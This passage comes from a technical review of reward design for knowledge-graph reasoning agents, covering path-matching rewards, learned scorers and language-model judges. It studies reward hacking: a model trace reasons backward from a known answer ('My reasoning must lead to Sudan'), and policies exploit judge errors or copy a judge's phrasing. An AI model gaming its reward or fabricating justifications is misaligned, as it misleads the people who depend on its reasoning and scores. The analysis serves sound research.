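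Stephen and Jha try to choose better reference paths by penalising the 1% of entities with the most links, giving less weight to vague relations such as "associated with", and discarding any path whose two ends already have a direct link. *PathReasoner-R1* (2026), a model for medical images, compares entity names by the similarity of their vectors rather than by matching words, so a synonym can earn credit.

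### Whether a matching trace explains the answer

A path reward can check whether certain words appear in a trace, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. A trace that mentions brain neoplasms only to dismiss them earns the same credit as one that relies on them. The reward also doesn't penalize errors elsewhere in the trace. In the Ewing's sarcoma example, the model describes the 17-year-old patient as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and contradicts its argument about contraception.

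*Explore-on-Graph* contains a clearer case of a trace that does not explain the answer. The question is which country imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736, and the correct answer is Sudan. The graph in the prompt contains trade links but no ISO numbers, so it cannot distinguish Sudan from Japan's other trading partners. The trace nevertheless contains a statement that the correct answer is Sudan, a search for a route from Japan to Sudan, and the sentence "My reasoning must lead to Sudan." These are followed by an assumption that Sudan must have the right ISO number because it is the answer.

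Yan and colleagues present this example as evidence of successful exploration. Their training prompt does not give the model the answer, so the model may have recalled Sudan from memory. The habit of starting from an answer and then finding a route to it probably came from supervised training, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct answers in its prompt when it wrote the example traces. A path reward would not discourage this habit, since such a trace can match every reference triple.

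A researcher could test whether a trace matters by replacing an important entity in it with a wrong one, having the model continue from there, and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the model is probably getting its answers some other way. Neither Kansal and Jha nor Yan and colleagues report such a test.

RoE avoids part of this problem because the paths it lists determine which links it sees next, so they record its actual search. But Han and colleagues intend the reward for new answers to encourage the model to use its internal knowledge as well as the paths it has explored. RoE can therefore earn a reward by naming a correct answer from memory before any of its paths has reached that answer.

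## 2025 and 2026: rewards scored by trained models and language-model judges

A reward for matching a reference path works only if the designer has found the right path, and it can miss sound reasoning that is worded differently. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 use a model to score the agent instead. Lin and colleagues used an embedding model to score answers in 2018, and DIVINE learned its reward from example paths in 2019, but the newer scorers can also process questions and reasoning in ordinary language. People still supply the labels, grading instructions and weights, which largely determine what earns a reward.

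### Reward on Path: learning a score from the answers

*Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions and their listed answers to train a small model to distinguish paths that follow the question from paths that reach a listed answer another way. For example, one CWQ question asks which language people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. A one-hop path goes from the newspaper to the language it is written in. A two-hop path goes from the newspaper to its area of circulation and then to the languages spoken there. Both paths reach a listed answer, but only the two-hop path follows the question.

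A program finds every relation path from the question's entity to a listed answer, up to two hops for WebQSP and three for CWQ, and adds a random sample of paths that do not reach one. The model takes the question and the relation names in path i as input and outputs a raw score s_i, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1.

Gao and colleagues put all the paths that reach an answer a into one group, called a bag, B_a. The bag's score is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the highest-scoring path:

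$$\hat y_a=\sum_{i\in B_a}\omega_i\,\sigma(s_i)\qquad \omega_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in B_a}e^{s_j}}$$

Each path also has an impurity ξ_i, which is the share of the entities it reaches that are not listed answers. With N candidate paths and a set A of reachable answers, training minimises:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\log \hat y_a-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\log\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big)$$

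The first term is small when every bag has a high score, and the second is small when impure paths have low scores. Gao and colleagues call this objective asymmetric because it credits whole bags but penalizes single paths.

If a bag holds two paths with scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the first path gets nearly all the weight and the bag scores 0.95. The model can therefore leave the second path's score near zero with almost no penalty. An objective that labels every answer-reaching path as good would keep pushing that score up.

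Impurity is nearly the same as the spuriousness measure of Jiang and colleagues, except that it counts entities instead of walks. It also treats true but unlisted answers as errors, and it can't separate two paths that both reach only listed answers. To choose between such paths, the model has to rely on other questions, in which similar wording goes with similar relations. The weighting then widens any gap between their scores. If two such paths score 0.73 and 0.50, the update to the first one's raw score is about nine times as large. This could also entrench a wrong path that happens to score higher early in training. In the *Khorshid* example, the model shifted gradually to the two-hop path during training.

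### What the learned score trains

Gao and colleagues use the frozen scorer to train a language model that writes a whole sequence of relations at once, without observing the graph between hops. A program follows the sequence through the graph, and GPT-4o answers the question from the entities it finds. In the first training stage, distillation, the language model learns to imitate the scorer's preferences among answer-reaching paths. It then trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on its own paths, which earn σ(s) if they reach a listed answer and 0 otherwise.

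The table gives the F1 of the final answers:

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| Scorer trained with every answer-reaching path labelled good | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| Scorer trained to rank answer-reaching paths above the rest | 76.1 | 57.9 |
| Scorer that does not read the question | 62.6 | 46.8 |
| Distillation without GRPO | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with a 1-or-0 answer reward | 80.6 | 61.0 |
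| GRPO without distillation | 44.9 | 37.2 |
| No scorer: imitate all answer-reaching paths equally, then GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward | 77.8 | 59.5 |

Labelling a path as good whenever it reached the answer lowered performance by more than five points on each benchmark. The resulting scorer was worse than having no scorer, so a learned reward does not help if the labels are too crude.

Most of the benefit comes before reinforcement learning starts. GRPO with the learned reward added 1.1 points on WebQSP and 1.3 points on CWQ. The full method had a standard deviation of 0.6 on WebQSP over three runs. GRPO with only the answer reward added nothing. Without distillation, the language model probably struggled to write any valid paths, since the graph has 7,058 relations.

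The scores also improved two other retrievers, neither of which used reinforcement learning. RoG, a language model that writes relation paths, normally learns from the shortest paths to the answer. When it learned from the highest-scoring path instead, its F1 rose from 67.0 to 72.4 on WebQSP and from 53.6 to 57.7 on CWQ. SubgraphRAG, which selects individual triples, gained 2.1 and 1.3 points when Gao and colleagues weighted its training paths by their scores.

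### RANGER: a language model grades the finished walk

Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026), in *RANGER*, train an agent that does walk link by link, much like MINERVA. It is a small network that learns from scratch. When a walk ends, a language model with 24 billion parameters, Mistral Small, reads the triples the agent has collected and a list of correct statements that the agent was meant to support. It gives one of three grades:

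- **1** if at least one of the statements follows logically from the triples.
- **0.5** if some triples are useful but necessary information is missing.
- **0** if the triples are unrelated to the statements.

The agent can earn the full reward without stopping at the answer if it has collected the evidence along the way. It can also reach the answer and earn less. For example, a query may ask for the academic advisor of the mathematician Ramanujan, with G. H. Hardy as the answer. The agent can walk from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan asymptotic formula and then to Hardy, who studied it. MINERVA would give this walk a reward of 1, although a shared formula does not show that Hardy was Ramanujan's advisor.

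As with MINERVA, the training queries come from facts in the graph. The judge checks answers only against these facts, so a walk that proves a true but unlisted answer cannot receive the full grade. The embedding scores of 2018, by contrast, could give such answers a high reward.

### The judge compared with a heuristic reward

For comparison, Mikhaylov and colleagues trained the same agent with a heuristic reward of 1 for ending at a listed answer. The agent struggled to learn from this final reward alone, so they added a small dense reward, which the agent can earn at every step. The dense reward is 0.01 times the difference between the agent's current distance to the nearest answer and the shortest distance so far on the walk.

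The table gives the correctness of the final answers, graded by another language model that had the reference answers. Each result covers 150 questions. The combined set-up adds the agent's triples to those from WaterCircles, a hand-written search program. WaterCircles alone scored 0.673 on HotpotQA, 0.850 on TriviaQA and 0.467 on DiaASQ, a set of questions about dialogues.

| Questions | Set-up | Algorithm | Judge's reward | Heuristic reward |
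|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Agent alone | GRPO | 0.697 | 0.677 |
| HotpotQA | Agent alone | PPO | 0.691 | 0.657 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | GRPO | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | PPO | 0.767 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA | Combined | GRPO | 0.887 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Combined | PPO | 0.870 | 0.853 |
| DiaASQ | Combined | GRPO | 0.503 | 0.493 |
| DiaASQ | Combined | PPO | 0.480 | 0.500 |

The judge's reward did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the margins are small. A difference of 0.020 equals three questions out of 150, and Mikhaylov and colleagues report no variation between training runs. By exact match with the reference answer, the agent with the judge's reward ranged from three fewer correct answers than the heuristic agent to five more. The consistent direction is some evidence that the judge's reward helps, but not enough to say how much.

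Mikhaylov and colleagues also found no benefit from adding the dense reward to the judge's grades. They think this is likely because the dense reward drives the agent quickly towards answer entities, while the judge rewards broader exploration. The dense reward's formula is consistent with that explanation. An agent two hops from the answer loses 0.01 if it steps away to collect evidence, and it does not get this back when it returns, as it would under potential-based shaping. GRPO can magnify this loss when all walks in a group get the same grade. However, Mikhaylov and colleagues give no figures for this experiment and did not test the explanation separately.

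### KG-Hopper: a judge for the written reasoning

In KG-Hopper, Wang and Yu use Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size of the agent, to score the agent's whole written reasoning trace between 0 and 1 for how logical it is. A much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, separately checks whether the final answer means the same as the reference answer.

In Wang and Yu's experiments, removing the reasoning score lowered accuracy by an average of 2.0 points on eight benchmarks, while removing either the search bonus or the format reward lowered it by less than half a point. Removing the answer reward lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, although they write that the reasoning score matters most.

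The two scores have equal weight in the sum. A wrong answer with a trace that the judge rates nearly perfect therefore receives almost as much reward as a right answer with a trace that it rates worthless.

Wang and Yu also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was right without a reference answer, and the agent's accuracy fell by an average of 5.0 points. On CWQ, it fell from 61.1% to 53.5%. GPT-4o by itself answers only 41.8% of CWQ questions correctly, so it often lacks the knowledge to grade the agent's answers.

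### A judge of medical paths that did not learn to diagnose

Judging a path should be easier than finding one, and learning to judge paths might also improve a model's reasoning. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with notes on intensive-care patients. A program extracted medical terms from each note and followed up to two links from each term in a UMLS graph. It labelled paths valid if they ended at a diagnosis doctors had recorded for the patient, and invalid otherwise.

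The models then had to pick the one valid path out of ten. The table shows the best path judge for each model. Both scores measure word overlap with the correct output on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Choosing the path: untrained | Trained | Writing the diagnosis: untrained | Trained on paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 85.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.8 | 77.2 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
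| Gemma-7B | 27.0 | 84.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 |

Path training made Qwen2.5 excellent at judging but worse at diagnosis. Gemma's diagnostic performance stayed about the same. Qwen3's improved, but a version trained directly on diagnosis scored 22.2. Path training transferred better to multiple-choice medical questions, where the best path-trained versions beat the untrained models by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5 and by more than 12 for each of the others.

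The labels may be part of the problem. One path labeled valid goes from "elevated K" (high potassium) to a list of terms related to chronic kidney disease, and from there to "K excess", another term on the list. Two terms being on the same list is a poor reason for a diagnosis, but the path reaches the correct answer. The judge therefore learns from the same signal as MINERVA, with the same spurious paths.

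The skill was also narrow, since supervised training on choices among ten paths lowered Qwen2.5's score on choices between two paths from 78.8 to 34.0. The results show that a model can score highly on a path-judging test without being able to judge paths well in general. Khatwani and colleagues did not train a search agent with their judges, so they did not directly test how well the judges work as rewards.

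### What people still decide

None of the four designs removes the need for human choices:

| Design | Labels | Rules and instructions | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on Path | Listed answers | Bags, impurity penalty, hop limit, number of sampled failures | Equal weight for the two terms; no reward for missing the answer |
| RANGER | Facts in the graph | Definitions of the three grades | 1, 0.5 and 0 |
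| KG-Hopper | Listed answers | Choice of judge; the paper does not print its grading instructions | Up to 1 for reasoning, 1 for the answer, 0.8 for searches, 0.5 for format |
| Khatwani and colleagues | Recorded diagnoses | Two-hop limit, selection of relations, number of candidate paths | 1 for the labelled path, 0 otherwise, in GRPO training |

These choices can matter as much as the weights in a hand-written formula. In RANGER, a route that always yields relevant but insufficient triples earns the middle grade of 0.5, while a route that proves the fact 45% of the time and otherwise finds nothing earns 0.45 on average. The agent should therefore prefer the first route, even though it never proves the fact. If the middle grade were 0.25, the agent should prefer the second. Mikhaylov and colleagues report no test of other values.

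### How a policy exploits a judge's errors

A judge's mistake affects training only if the policy produces the output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with mathematics problems and seven judges, one of which accepted a lone opening bracket as the answer to 63% of the problems. For each flawed pattern, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

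The same arithmetic applies to walks. Suppose 20% of an agent's walks are spurious ones through a well-connected entity, and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of them. Another 2% are sound, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Rewarded spurious walks then make up 6% of all walks, and rewarded sound walks make up 1.8%. The agent can then settle on the spurious walks, as it can with a terminal reward.

Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted attempt is often the only one with a reward. Under GRPO, if the judge accepts only one attempt out of eight, that attempt has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each accepted attempt if the judge accepts six.

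When the program hides a fact and the graph contains no other evidence for it, the agent can earn a 1 only if the judge makes a mistake. Mikhaylov and colleagues believe that many of RANGER's training queries are hard in this sense, since the average reward never exceeded 0.2. They take this to suggest that at most a fifth of walks prove the target fact. The share could be much lower, because walks graded 0.5 also contribute to the average.

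In the mathematics experiments, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flawed patterns in the policy beforehand, because their ordinary model almost never produced them and did not exploit its judge within 300 training steps. This step is unnecessary for a graph-walking agent, which takes spurious walks from the start.

RANGER provides the closest thing to a measured case of an agent exploiting its judge in graph search. Mikhaylov and colleagues trained the agent with judges of 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters. The smallest judge gave the highest rewards during training, yet its agent produced the worst answers, below even WaterCircles. The largest judge was the strictest, and its agent did slightly better than the one trained with the 24-billion-parameter judge. They suggest that small judges more often reward irrelevant paths and that agents may exploit this, but they did not check the grades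 against human labels. A judge that overrated every walk would also give high rewards and teach the agent little, so exploitation is plausible but not established.

A larger or more accurate judge isn't always safer. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one.

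How easily a policy can exploit its reward also depends on what it is free to output. RANGER's agent can only choose among existing links, so it cannot influence the judge through wording. KG-Hopper's agent writes the text that the judge reads, and could learn to use phrases that sound logical. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this happening in a different task, where an agent learned to match its judge's phrasing and scored higher without identifying defects any more precisely. Wang and Yu report no such behaviour in KG-Hopper, though its responses did grow longer during training. KG-R1, the agent in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, had the most freedom, since it could even invent search results.

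Designers can limit the risk by using the judge only before training, as Yan and colleagues do to filter their reference paths. The judge then never scores the policy's output, so the policy cannot learn to exploit new mistakes the judge makes.

### Sound reasoning that exact matching misses

The main argument for judges is that exact matching also makes mistakes. One of Khatwani and colleagues' models predicted "hyperkalemia" where the label was "K excess", and exact matching counted this as wrong even though both terms name the same condition. In an example from Wang and Yu, the graph lists Utah's time zone as "Mountain Time Zone" and the model answers "Mountain Standard Time". A judge could accept both answers. It could also accept either route to Churchill's nephews, regardless of which one the designer chose as the reference.

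This argument is strongest when the judge has a reference answer and only has to recognise different wording. The drop in KG-Hopper's accuracy without reference answers shows how much the reference contributes. Judging whether a path is a good reason for an answer is harder. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o and their own small scorer rank the paths that reached the answer, using questions that neither had been trained on in the experiment. GPT-4o put the reference path first for 83.3% of the WebQSP questions but only 59.7% of the more complex CWQ questions. The small scorer did so for 88.3% and 70.3%.

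Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may be sound alternatives, because this test also relies on exact matching. In *KARMA* (2026), GPT-4 and a separate scoring method chose the same path out of four 74.8% of the time. In some disagreements, the two paths differed only in which of two blood-pressure drugs they passed through, so both could be reasonable. But in 40.9% of the disagreements, GPT-4's explanation mentioned an entity from a path it had not chosen, which suggests that some of its choices were careless. In the *Khorshid* example, a GPT-4o judge preferred the one-hop path, which leads from the newspaper to its own language and skips the region that the question asks about.

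Neither error rate is known for the judges that trained RANGER and KG-Hopper, because nobody compared their grades with human labels. Before training, a designer could run a judge on the human-labelled paths from the 2021 benchmark and count how many unreasonable paths it accepts and how many reasonable ones it rejects. Following Lyu and colleagues, the designer should then weight the wrongly accepted paths by how often the untrained agent takes them.
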